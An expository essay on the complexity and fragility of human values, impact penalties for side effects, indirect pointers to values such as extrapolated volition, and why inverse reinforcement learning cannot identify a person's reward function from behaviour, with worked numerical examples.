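- *Intrinsic complexity.* Human values consist of many independent facts that no single simple rule generates.
- *Incompressibility.* Attempts to reduce them to a simple principle fail, and no simple instruction happens to lead to good outcomes anyway.
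- *Fragility.* If a specification of them is slightly wrong, the value of the result falls off steeply.

To argue for intrinsic complexity, Yudkowsky started from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes health, consciousness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, fairness, adventure and a good reputation. People often try to shorten such lists by arguing that one item, such as freedom, is only a means to another, such as happiness. Yudkowsky replied that a weak machine whose only goal was happiness might give people a little more freedom if it had no better method. A powerful machine would search for more effective methods, and might end up creating a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom. He had made the same point in *Fake Utility Functions*, a 2007 blog post, where he observed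 that a mother does not derive her love for her daughter from some other value.

He contrasted values with factual reasoning, which may have a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to find fruit trees and recognise dangerous snakes, and this gave them enough of that core for their descendants to work out how the planets move. A machine that has learned to answer many kinds of factual question should also be able to answer new kinds. But if values have no such core, a machine that behaves well on three kinds of moral problem may still fail on a fourth. The contrast is slightly overstated, because which hypothesis counts as simpler depends on the language used to describe it. Still, learners with different ideas of simplicity tend to agree as they gather evidence, whereas no amount of evidence about planets would make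 two agents' goals agree.

Some critics think values do have a core. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argued that they have a "generative rational structure", so a learner can infer a person's values from her other values as well as from her behaviour. For instance, a learner that knew a patient wanted to keep composing music could predict that she would mind a drug that dulled her hearing, even if it had never seen her refuse one. This could greatly reduce what a machine has to learn about each person. But the inference has to start from some values, and it is hard to see how a learner could infer that someone values friendship from the fact that she values beauty.

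Another possibility is that infants begin with a few drives, such as hunger, pain and a liking for company, and learn the rest. A commenter under *Fake Utility Functions* suggested that people acquire morality much as they acquire knowledge, and that AIs may need upbringings too. If so, K(values) is at most roughly K(drives) + K(learning rule) + K(experience). The drives and the learning rule might be quite simple, and values would be complicated only because human lives are. This does not help the machine Yudkowsky had in mind, which takes in no further data, because its programmers would have to write in the experience as well. But a machine that could observe human upbringings would lack only the drives and the learning rule. These would have to be the human ones, since a cat that grows up in the same house as a child does not come to care about fairness.

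The size of the genome, given the machinery that reads it, limits how complicated the innate part of human values can be. The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. By the count above, six billion bits could specify any good-or-bad utility function of 32 variables, but not of 33. People care about more than 33 things, so whatever part of their values is innate must have considerable structure. Still, the limit is too high to undermine Yudkowsky's argument, which used a specification of 1,000 bytes as its running example. If only a ten-thousandth of the genome concerned motivation, that would still be 75,000 bytes.

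The Kolmogorov complexity of human values could also be small because it ignores how long a program takes to run. A very short program might simulate one evolutionary history after another until it found a species much like humans, and then output that species' values. Yudkowsky excluded such programs because they would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and might create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. His thesis is therefore about descriptions that people could feasibly and acceptably use, not about Kolmogorov complexity in the strict sense.

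### Simple principles and small errors

Incompressibility has to be tested one proposal at a time. Yudkowsky's examples were Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all value to pleasure and Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce it to compressing what one perceives. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, tested several such theories by imagining an enormously powerful genie that enforces whatever moral theory it is given with complete literalness. If told to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel any. If pleasure is defined more carefully, as the "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, the genie might alter people's brains so that lying on the ground feels as good as anything can. If told to minimize suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If told to satisfy people's desires, it rewires people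 to want something easy to provide.

These examples are persuasive against the theories they cover, although a committed hedonist might accept the tiny minds. Muehlhauser and Helm called the examples intuition pumps. Yudkowsky conceded that there is no central demonstration that every proposal must fail, and argued instead that success is unlikely in advance because compressible strings are rare. But human values came from evolution and upbringing, which tend to produce patterns, so the statistics of random strings are weak evidence here.

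The compression bound also applies only to exact copies. A camera can store a photograph in a tenth of the space with little visible loss. If a rough version of human values were good enough, it might be much shorter than the exact one, so Yudkowsky also needed the claim that value is fragile. He gave the example of a machine that has 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification and produces none of the value, because the missing part is the requirement that someone be conscious to live the good life it describes. In *Fake Utility Functions*, he imagined a machine that gives people everything they want for themselves except control over their own lives, and thought the result could be worse than death.

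Whether values are fragile depends on how they combine. Suppose that twenty goods contribute equally to a utility function and add up. A machine that ignores one of them loses at most 5% of the possible value, as long as the neglected good can't become actively bad. If the goods multiply instead, ignoring one can lose everything. For example, a world without consciousness would be worth nothing, however beautiful it was. An additive utility function therefore takes less information to specify and is less fragile than one whose goods interact. Consciousness seems to multiply the value of other things, but a good reputation seems more like something one adds.

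In an essay series on "otherness and control", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the accusation that people who worry about AI want too much control over the values that steer the future. He thought the idea that value is fragile should make this accusation more uncomfortable. One reason might be that people's values also differ from one another. If a 5% error in values ruins everything, then two neighbours whose values differ by 5% should each dread the other's ideal world.

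*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a lower bound on how much information about the true reward function an AI's objective must contain if the AI is to avoid catastrophe. Unlike the simple count, this bound allows for the possibility that a safe outcome is unattainable, in which case the objective must also identify alternatives. If each safe outcome is attainable with probability p, independently of the others, the AI will go through 1/p of them on average to find one it can reach. So if it took 30 bits to identify a safe outcome, and only one in a hundred were attainable, the objective would need about 3,000 bits. If safe outcomes had a lot in common, a single description could presumably cover many of them with far fewer bits.

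In the discussion under Yudkowsky's page, one participant doubted that the degree of complexity matters much. The participant argued that even if everyone were certain they wanted only diamonds, nobody would be ready to commit irrevocably to a written definition of that goal. The reply was that complexity matters even for modest tasks, because someone who asks a machine to paint all the cars pink needs it to do so without filling the galaxies with pink cars.

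### Categories that depend on values

Any request like this one carries an unspoken condition that the machine should do nothing terrible, and "terrible" is a value-laden category, which makes it hard to teach by example. The programmers in Arbital's frozen brain example also tell the machine to ask about doubtful cases, such as chimpanzees. But the simplest category that fits their examples probably excludes the brain, and the machine may be so confident of this that it will not ask. People hesitate to harm the brain because somebody might one day revive its owner. That possibility made no difference to any of the training cases, so adding more examples like rocks and shoes would not help.

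The same difficulty arises when someone wants a good-enough simulation of a human brain. Brains are almost certainly chaotic, so no simulation will match one exactly. A simulation that develops psychosis is not good enough, but one that occasionally chooses a different word may be, because people care less about that change. Arbital suggested looking for a broader set of properties that includes everything people care about, along with plenty that they don't. If a simulation preserved the whole set, the programmers would not have to specify which properties matter.

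For side effects, the broader category is "any impact". With twenty yes-or-no variables, "change as few of these as possible" is a short rule. "Change none of the ones people mind" needs another 20 bits, one for each variable, to specify which those are. If people mind some changes only in certain combinations, the number of bits rises towards the million in the table. But the shorter rule also discourages changes that people would welcome.

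### How impact measures have fared

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) helped make side effects a research topic in machine learning. It suggested that side effects may be more similar from task to task than main goals are, so a machine could learn to avoid them in one task and use what it learned in others. It also considered a penalty on "empowerment", which measures how much information an agent's actions carry about what happens next. But if someone records everything the agent does, its empowerment is at its maximum, even if the agent changes almost nothing else.

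*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) summarizes two measures from later work that became standard. *Relative reachability* penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach, which discourages irreversible actions such as breaking a vase. *Attainable utility preservation* gives the agent auxiliary reward functions and penalizes actions that change how well it could pursue them. The idea is that an action with large effects on many auxiliary goals probably also has a large effect on people's real goals, even if nobody has written those down.

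Suppose a machine has three auxiliary goals and could score 10, 8 and 5 on them if it did nothing. It can make a cancer drug quickly by taking over a hospital's power supply, after which it could score only 2, 8 and 1. The changes are 8, 0 and 4, so the penalty is 12. A slower method would leave it able to score 9, 8 and 3, for a penalty of 3. The quick method is worth 10 to the task and the slow one 6. The machine maximizes V − μP, where V is the value of the task, P is the penalty and μ is the penalty's strength:

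- If μ is 0.1, the quick method scores 8.8 and the slow one 5.7, so the machine takes over the power supply.
- If μ is 1, the quick method scores −2 and the slow one 3, so the machine uses the slow one.
- If μ is 3, both methods score less than 0, so the machine does nothing.

Only values of μ between about 0.44 and 2 produce the behaviour people want, and the machine cannot identify this range from the penalty alone. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes this dilemma and treats how to use a penalty as an open problem, even when the penalty measures impact correctly.

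A designer must also choose a baseline to measure change against. The obvious choice is the starting state, but then the machine is penalized for changes it did not cause, and may try to prevent them. Another option is the world as it would be if the machine had never acted, but this can penalize the machine repeatedly for a single action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) reviews the choice of baseline, the way of measuring deviation from it and the strength of the penalty. It finds all three difficult in practice and identifies further fundamental problems, but still considers the approach promising.

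These measures have a more basic weakness in whose options they protect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) introduced a related method that rewards an agent for remaining able to do other tasks later. According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), this method and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own futures. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a machine that helps one person while steadily reducing a bystander's influence. A measure based on reachability registers no change as long as every state stays reachable by some route, even if the bystander can no longer reach it by his own actions.

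Recent work has addressed some of these problems, often by restoring information about people or their concerns. *Calibrating Conservatism* replaces the fixed penalty strength with one that adjusts during use, and guarantees a limit on how often violations occur. It also lets designers replace the auxiliary goals with any scoring function, but someone has to choose one that reflects what matters. The mother-child proposal requires that an action be acceptable to the people it affects before the machine considers its own objective. *HarvestBench* (2026), a test for language-model agents, measures whether an agent will spend extra fuel to avoid killing animals when its instructions never mention them. A good score requires caring about animals in particular, not just leaving the world undisturbed.

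"Any impact" is therefore less simple than it looked. It may still take fewer bits than "bad impact", but someone has to choose the variables, the baseline and the strength of the penalty, and sensible choices draw on some idea of what people mind. Knowing what trade-off an AI should make also does not tell anyone how to train that motive into it, which is why *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) presents its results as "a very small contribution".

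### A short pointer to the right part

The counting so far has assumed that a designer must describe human values from scratch, but this may be unnecessary if the machine already has a good model of the world, because that model includes people. To predict which side effects patients will complain about, for example, the model must contain the information about their values that shows up in their complaints. The designer might then only have to tell the machine where in its model to find that information.

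Suppose that a full description of human values would take a million bytes, or eight million bits, and that the machine's world model already contains it. It takes 33 bits to pick out one of eight billion people, and 40 bits to pick out one of a trillion parts of the model. Perhaps a few hundred more would tell the machine how to read that part and use it as a goal. K(utility function) would then be eight million bits, but K(utility function | world model) would be only a few hundred. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives an example of a short pointer to human values, which is to tell the machine to maximize "the hidden utility function in your brain".

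A commenter under *Fake Utility Functions* made the same objection, distinguishing absolute from relative complexity. The commenter argued that a genie that wanted only to interpret instructions correctly would not need a complete morality in advance, because it could learn what it needed and ask when unsure. Another commenter replied that language alone is not enough. A machine that follows the words "get grandma out of the burning house" might use an ejector seat, and to do what the speaker means, it would have to model the speaker's whole state of mind. This reply partly supports the objection, since a machine that already had such a model would not need anyone to supply it.

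Yudkowsky's thesis allows for pointers. *Complexity of value* denies only that there is a simple "non-meta" solution, and he explained in the comments that a machine that models what people want, or asks about ambiguous cases, counts as a meta solution. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he called setting an AI's values "an extremely meta operation". His claim in *Value-laden* that even a machine with an excellent world model might need a long message is more open to the objection, because the message can be short if a short pointer exists. He is still right that nobody has found one. Arbital lists as unsolved the problem of finding a simple rule that takes in observations of people and outputs their true values.

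The pointer may be longer than a file name. A model might predict complaints well without storing a utility function anywhere, just as a person can predict a friend's order in a restaurant without knowing what she wants from life. Determining what a system values from its physical or computational structure is a philosophical problem in its own right, according to *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020). The machine would also have to separate people's values from their mistakes, and behaviour alone may not be enough to do this.

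People's own evaluations are also rough. When someone compares two options, she considers only a small part of what she knows about the world, whereas her true values would presumably take everything into account. *The Pointers Problem* observes that it is easy to say that people cannot evaluate their values precisely, but hard to specify what more precise evaluation would mean. One proposal defines this as the answer a person would give with help from assistants who had similar help themselves, so the pointer leads to a judgement that nobody has made yet.

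### Two attempts at a pointer

EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines the term as the attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes Yudkowsky's version, of the same name, in which an AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and then act on whatever most people would agree about.

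Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* illustrates extrapolation with a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator has only lemonade. Someone who brings the lemonade has extrapolated the friend's wishes by adding a fact the friend did not know. A fuller extrapolation would also let people consider more arguments and understand themselves better. If nearly everyone would then object to being turned into paperclips, but people still disagreed about pizza toppings, the AI would stop people from being turned into paperclips and would not intervene over toppings.

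Extrapolated volition looks like a short pointer, but Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* acknowledges that some of its terms, such as "know more" and "extrapolate", seem complicated and value-laden. For example, an extrapolated person should change her mind because of good arguments, not because she has seen a rotating pattern that scrambles her brain. The extrapolation therefore has to distinguish valid arguments from things that merely change people's minds, by standards that people would endorse. Arbital suggests that designers may first have to build a machine that can learn what its users mean, and then ask it to carry out the extrapolation. Partly for this reason, Yudkowsky did not recommend extrapolated volition as a goal for anyone's first advanced AI.

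Inconsistent preferences raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose a man prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Arbital lists four reasonable ways to help him: give him whatever he would pick from all three at once, give him whatever he would enjoy most, let him choose for himself, or work out what he would ask for after learning that his preferences are circular. All four are short instructions, but they may lead to different pizzas. Choosing between them takes only two bits, but more facts about how he picks or what he enjoys would not supply those bits.

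Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more mathematical pointer in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), the proposal combines a mathematical model of one human brain with a simulated environment in which that brain can spend centuries thinking about what is good. The utility function is whatever the brain finally decides on. This definition can be exact even if nobody can calculate the result, just as "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)" is a definite number that nobody knows. The machine would not necessarily have to run the simulation, because it could reason about its probable outcome. Christiano (2012) claimed only that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He did not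 think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

Christiano also answered the claim of fragility in a reply reproduced in *What is paul-boxing?*. He pointed out that if a slight error in a simulated brain leads to bad predictions, observers can quickly rule out the faulty model, so the brain's delicacy makes it easier to specify a person precisely. He also recommended that designers use language only for indirect instructions, such as doing whatever people want and asking them when the time comes. He thought such targets "much less fragile" than a direct description of value. The argument about brains seems right where someone can check a wrong model's predictions, but it does not help with parts of the definition that make no predictions, such as how long the simulated person should think.

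In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson, of the research group Orthogonal, tried to write out a pointer of this general kind in full. In their scheme, someone stores a question as data and later stores an answer. The machine's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question had been different. Defining this mathematically requires locating the stored question within a description of the whole world and replacing it with another. According to *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, the function that locates the data is expected to return "garbage" in the great majority of other worlds, and the hope is that the successful cases will outweigh the noise. Even a pointer to a single file is hard to write precisely when the file is a physical object and the machine has no list of files.

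*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that some apparently technical choices in Christiano's proposal are moral ones. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, so perhaps the simulated person should never be hungry. But people's sympathy for others may depend on their own capacity to suffer, so perhaps he sometimes should be. Someone would also have to choose whose brain to use and how many years of thought to allow. Ten such yes-or-no decisions would give 1,024 possible versions of the proposal. Even if each version led to a different utility function, specifying the right one would take only ten more bits, but a world model that predicted all 1,024 results perfectly would not determine which to use.

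## What the choices of a perfectly rational person leave open

To see the most that behaviour could reveal about someone's values, suppose that a machine observes a person who has true beliefs, plans perfectly and maximizes a single reward function. Unlimited observation gives the machine her complete policy, and it is also given the probability that each action leads to each state. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it under stated assumptions. Even in these ideal conditions, her reward function is not identifiable.

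### Which ambiguities matter

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of an agent that moves from one place to another. The agent may like the place it goes to or dislike the place it left. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because then every policy is equally good.

Some ambiguities, such as the arbitrary scale and zero point of any utility function, do not affect predictions about one person. When choices are spread over time, moving the zero point means adding the same amount to every daily reward, which is harmless as long as no plan changes the number of days. If a patient could end a treatment early, adding 5 to each day's reward would create a reason to prolong it. A machine that had to choose between two patients would also need some way to compare their scales.

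Amin and Singh distinguished two kinds of ambiguity in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). *Representational* ambiguity exists because several reward functions can express the same preferences, and they considered it superficial. *Experimental* ambiguity exists because the learner has watched the agent in too few environments, where an environment is the set of rules that determine where each action leads. Two reward functions can make the same actions best under the rules the learner has seen and different actions best under others. This matters for value learning because a machine that cures diseases or invents things changes the rules.

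### Rational choices that vary

If a perfectly rational person always took the best action, her policy would show which action was best but not by how much. Models therefore usually let her choices vary, so that she takes a slightly better action only slightly more often. The standard method in machine learning is *entropy-regularised* choice. In each state, she receives the reward for her action plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of her choice. Entropy measures unpredictability. It is 0 if she always does the same thing, and the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, if she is equally likely to take either of two actions.

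Economists reached the same formula by another route. Their *dynamic discrete choice* models describe decisions over time, such as when to replace a machine. In these models, a person always does what is best for her, but some of her reasons are temporary and hidden from observers. She might stay in today because her knee hurts. If the hidden reasons follow a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, they produce exactly the same choice probabilities as the entropy bonus. Kang (2026) proves this in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* and concludes that no record of states and actions can distinguish the two accounts.

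The difference would matter to a machine that chose on her behalf. Suppose she takes each of two actions half the time, and λ is 1. If she likes unpredictability for its own sake, a machine that tosses a coin for her gives her the full bonus of 0.693. If she has private reasons, she gains 0.693 on average by acting on them, and the coin toss gains her nothing. Watching her in more environments would not show which account is right, because both predict the same choices in all of them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, see no clear reason why people would care about entropy, which favours private reasons, but that is a judgement about people that the choices themselves do not support.

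### One policy, many reward functions

Let π(a|s) be the probability that she takes action a in state s, and let r(s,a) be her reward for doing so. The discount factor γ is the weight she gives to tomorrow's rewards relative to today's. V(s) is the value of being in state s, including everything she can expect afterwards. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing optimally from then on. If s′ is the next state, and E[V(s′)] is the average of V over the states that the action may lead to, three equations describe her:

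1. Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]
2. π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) divided by the sum of exp(Q(s,b)/λ) over all actions b
3. V(s) = λ log of that same sum

Taking the logarithm of the second equation and using the third gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting for Q from the first equation and rearranging gives:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The learner knows everything on the right-hand side except V, and it cannot work out V because any bounded function of the states gives an r that produces the same policy. If we choose such a V and calculate r from the formula, the first equation gives Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s). Substituting this into the third equation makes its right-hand side V(s) plus λ times the logarithm of the sum of her action probabilities. Those probabilities add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so we get V(s) back. The second equation then returns the policy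 π we started with.

So every choice of V yields a reward function that explains her behaviour perfectly. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that the formula covers every reward function behind a given policy in a given environment.

With 100 states and 5 actions, the learner must find 500 rewards, but the policy has only 400 free numbers because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers open, one for each state. Rolland and colleagues reached the same count in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In terms of conditional complexity, the learner also needs a description of V to recover the rewards from the policy. That description could be short if V follows a simple pattern, but the policy does not contain it.

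The simplest choice is V = 0, which makes the reward λ log π(a|s). Someone with this reward function enjoys each action as much as she tends to do it. Rawat and Rust call this a "trivial estimator", because anyone can calculate it from any policy and it always fits.

The term V(s) − γE[V(s′)] was already familiar from work on training robots. Engineers often add extra rewards to guide a robot towards its goal, and want to avoid changing what it finally learns to do. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that extra rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged. The technique is called *potential shaping*, and V is the potential. It works because the extra rewards cancel out along any route. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects:

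(V(s₀) − γV(s₁)) + γ(V(s₁) − γV(s₂)) + γ²(V(s₂) − γV(s₃)) + … = V(s₀)

The total depends only on the agent's starting point, which the agent cannot change. Economists had their own version of the problem, and Rawat and Rust list Hotz and Miller (1993) and Rust (1994) among its early statements. Kang reports that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that two reward functions that produce the same choice probabilities in a discrete choice model can differ only by a potential.

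Potential shaping is one of several *invariances*, or changes to a reward function that a given kind of data cannot reveal. Skalse and colleagues (2023) identified the invariances of several kinds of data and which uses of a reward function they affect. For example, when a reward depends on where an action leads, behaviour can reveal only the average reward over the possible destinations. A learner cannot distinguish an action that gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability from one that always gives 5, unless the probabilities change.

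### Two rooms and a door

Ruth and Clara each live in a house with two rooms, A and B. Every hour, each of them presses one of two buttons, "stay" or "switch", and "switch" opens the door and takes her to the other room. Both women press each button half the time in both rooms. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.9. The logarithm of 0.5 is −0.693, so the formula gives these rewards if Ruth's V is 0 in both rooms and Clara's is 10 in A and 0 in B:

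| Room and button | Ruth's reward | Clara's reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.693 | −0.693 + 10 − 9 = 0.307 |
| A, switch | −0.693 | −0.693 + 10 − 0 = 9.307 |
| B, stay | −0.693 | −0.693 + 0 − 0 = −0.693 |
| B, switch | −0.693 | −0.693 + 0 − 9 = −9.693 |

Ruth doesn't mind which button she presses. Clara loves pressing "switch" in A and hates pressing it in B, yet she presses it no more often in A than Ruth does. If Clara presses it in A, she gets 9.307 now and ends up in a room worth nothing to her. If she presses "stay", she gets 0.307 now and is still in A an hour later. Being there is worth 10 to her then, or 9 now, so both options come to 9.307.

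While the doors work, a learner cannot tell the two women apart, however long it watches them. Then the doors jam, so that "switch" leaves each woman in the same room. Both buttons now lead to the same future, and only the immediate rewards matter. In room A, "switch" gives Clara a reward 9 higher than "stay" does, so she presses it about 8,100 times for every time she presses "stay". In room B, she almost always presses "stay". Ruth still presses each button half the time.

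While the doors work, a machine that makes plans for the two women can mistake one for the other without doing harm. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that behaviour identifies the *difference* in value between any two policies, though not the rewards themselves. For example, starting in room A, always pressing "stay" and always pressing "switch" each have a total discounted reward of −6.93 for Ruth and 3.07 for Clara. A machine that mistook Clara for Ruth would get both totals wrong by 10 but would still be right that the two plans are equally good for her.

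This may be why the method can work well in practice despite the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust describe a reward function for travellers that researchers estimated from 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Roads follow much the same rules from one week to the next, so errors in V may have had little effect.

Fu and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment in which the rules did change. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk from demonstrations, and then they disabled two of its legs. One training method, generative adversarial imitation learning, produces a reward that depends on how the original body moves, and the robot failed completely with it. Another, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, is designed to separate the potential from the rest of the reward, and the robot developed a new crawling gait with it. The separation is therefore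 possible, but this method is guaranteed to achieve it only under restrictive conditions.

### When the learner does not know what people believe

So far, the learner has known what the women believed about the doors. If it also has to infer beliefs, it faces another ambiguity, because someone may act a certain way either because she thinks an outcome is likely or because she cares a lot about it.

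Suppose Margaret and Joan are recovering from the same illness. Margaret thinks she has a 50% chance of a relapse, and money would be worth the same to her whether or not she relapsed. Joan thinks her chance is only 20%, but money would be worth four times as much to her if she relapsed. Margaret's probabilities of staying well and relapsing are (0.5, 0.5), and her weights on money in those states are (1, 1). Joan's probabilities are (0.8, 0.2) and her weights are (0.625, 2.5).

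An insurance policy costs £100 if the buyer stays well and leaves her £150 better off if she relapses. Its value is the sum, over the two outcomes, of probability × weight × payoff. For Margaret, that is 0.5 × 1 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1 × 150 = 25. For Joan, it is 0.8 × 0.625 × (−100) + 0.2 × 2.5 × 150 = 25. Only the product of probability and weight affects the decision, and that product is 0.5 for each woman in each outcome. They will therefore agree about every bet on a relapse.

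But if the true chance of relapse is 20%, Joan is right to buy the policy and Margaret is not, because its value to Margaret is −50. A helpful machine would tell Margaret her real odds and sell the policy to Joan, but it could not distinguish the two women by their purchases.

Watching how the two women respond to new evidence may not help either. If they agree about how reliable a medical test is, a result multiplies the odds each woman gives to a relapse by the same factor, so their choices still match afterwards. Both women can be rational, since they may have started with different evidence.

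One solution is to assume that the weights are the same in every state. A learner that did so would correctly infer Margaret's beliefs and get Joan's wrong. Economists more often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, though Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. If the reward is already known, a learner can instead infer beliefs from choices. Rawat and Rust cite Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game and inferred how the players believed the direction of a serve affects their chances. Unlike a tennis match, recovering from an illness has no score that everyone accepts.

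### More than one environment

Experimental ambiguity can disappear if the learner watches the same person under different rules. Suppose it watches Clara before and after her door jams. From the odds that she presses "switch" in room A afterwards, the learner can infer that the immediate reward of "switch" is 9 higher than that of "stay". Before the door jammed, she pressed both equally often, so the difference in future value must have exactly offset those 9. Therefore 0.9 × (V(A) − V(B)) = 9, and V(A) is 10 higher than V(B). The learner now knows all her rewards, except that it could add the same constant to each.

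Cao and colleagues proved the general result that two "sufficiently different" environments, or two different discount factors, are enough to recover a reward function up to a constant. If Clara had the same rewards but gave tomorrow half the weight of today, she would press "switch" in room A about 98% of the time even with a working door, while Ruth would still press it half the time. But the learner would need to find someone whose patience changed while her values did not, or two people with the same values and different patience. It would also have to know both discount factors, which researchers often simply assume.

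*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes "sufficiently different" precise: the reward stays ambiguous if a non-trivial potential in one environment and some potential in the second change the rewards in the same way.

A change to the environment can easily fail this test. Suppose that Clara's house has a third room, C, whose door keeps working when the one between A and B jams, and that C has a potential of 10 while the other rooms have 0. The jammed door does not affect her chance of getting into C from any room with any button, so this potential adds the same rewards before and after the jam, and the learner can't detect it. Someone would have to change the door to C to find out whether the potential is part of her reward function. A learner that watches a patient on several drugs can therefore discover a great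 deal about how she values her mood and still not know how she would feel about something that was equally easy or hard for her to get throughout.

A learner that could choose the environments would need few of them. Amin and Singh showed that for a problem with d states and an allowed error of ε, the required number of environments grows in proportion to log(d/ε). With an error of 0.01, going from a thousand states to a million multiplies that number by 1.6. Their algorithm also did much better in a simple maze than methods that use a single environment. But the learner must be able to put someone in any environment it likes, which is hardly acceptable with people.

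In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a person and a machine act together, so the person can actively show the machine what she wants. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that her utility function remains ambiguous if they share only one environment, and proposes watching people across several tasks.

Other people's behaviour is also part of the environment. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, consider rangers who want to predict where poachers will go. Suppose the rangers guard a site half the time. A poacher who gains 10 when it is unguarded and loses 10 when it is guarded gets 0 on average. So does a poacher who gains or loses only 2, and the two will behave identically. If the rangers cut their patrols to 10% of the time, the averages become 8 and 1.6, and the two poachers behave differently from each other.

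Bergerault and colleagues prove that watching an opponent's response to one fixed strategy is sometimes not enough, even with unlimited data, so the rangers have to vary their patrols on purpose. With K observations, the loss from a poor patrol strategy cannot in general shrink faster than 1/√K, so halving the loss takes four times as many observations. Their method achieves this rate apart from logarithmic factors, but it assumes that the rewards are a weighted sum of known features.

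### Fixing the answer in advance

Economists usually observe people in only one environment, so they add an assumption, or *normalisation*, that determines V. The most common one treats the reward for one action in each state, the *anchor action*, as known. In Rust's 1987 model of bus maintenance, the anchor action is to replace the engine, and the cost of a new engine gives its reward.

Suppose a learner assumes that pressing "stay" has a reward of 0 in both rooms. The formula for room A becomes 0 = −0.693 + V(A) − 0.9V(A), so V(A) is 6.93, and V(B) is the same. The reward for "switch" is then also 0 in both rooms. This is Ruth's reward function with a constant added, and the learner will reach it even if it is watching Clara. If it had known that Clara's true rewards for "stay" were 0.307 in room A and −0.693 in room B, it would have found that V(A) = 10 and V(B) = 0, and could then have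 calculated the rest of her rewards.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor can fit all of someone's behaviour and still mispredict what she will do in new circumstances. For value learning, Rawat and Rust's warning is more important. Any *policy* is compatible with a reward of 0 for "stay" in both rooms, but setting both rewards to 0 assumes that staying in A is as good as staying in B.

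An anchor is more convincing where there is an obvious way to opt out. Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments, in which giving up on a story has a reward of 0. Van der Laan and colleagues generalize this by letting a researcher fix the average reward of some reference policy in each state. But it isn't clear what the equivalent of giving up on a story would be for a cancer patient, since refusing treatment has consequences she cares about a great deal.

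Another option is to restrict the form of the reward function. If rewards depend only on the room and not on the button, the two buttons in room A must have equal rewards, and the formula then forces V(A) and V(B) to be equal. That rules out Clara altogether. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method that let the damaged robot crawl, relies on this restriction. Kang lists four conditions for it to recover the true reward up to a constant:

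- Rewards depend only on the state.
- Each action in each state has a single certain result.
- Every state can follow some other state or itself, and chains of states that share a possible predecessor connect them all.
- Training reaches an exact optimum.

If any of these conditions fails, the guarantee no longer holds. When actions have uncertain results, the method also requires that only a constant potential have the same expected next value whichever action the person takes. The first condition is also implausible for people, since a patient may care about an injection itself as well as the state of health it leads to.

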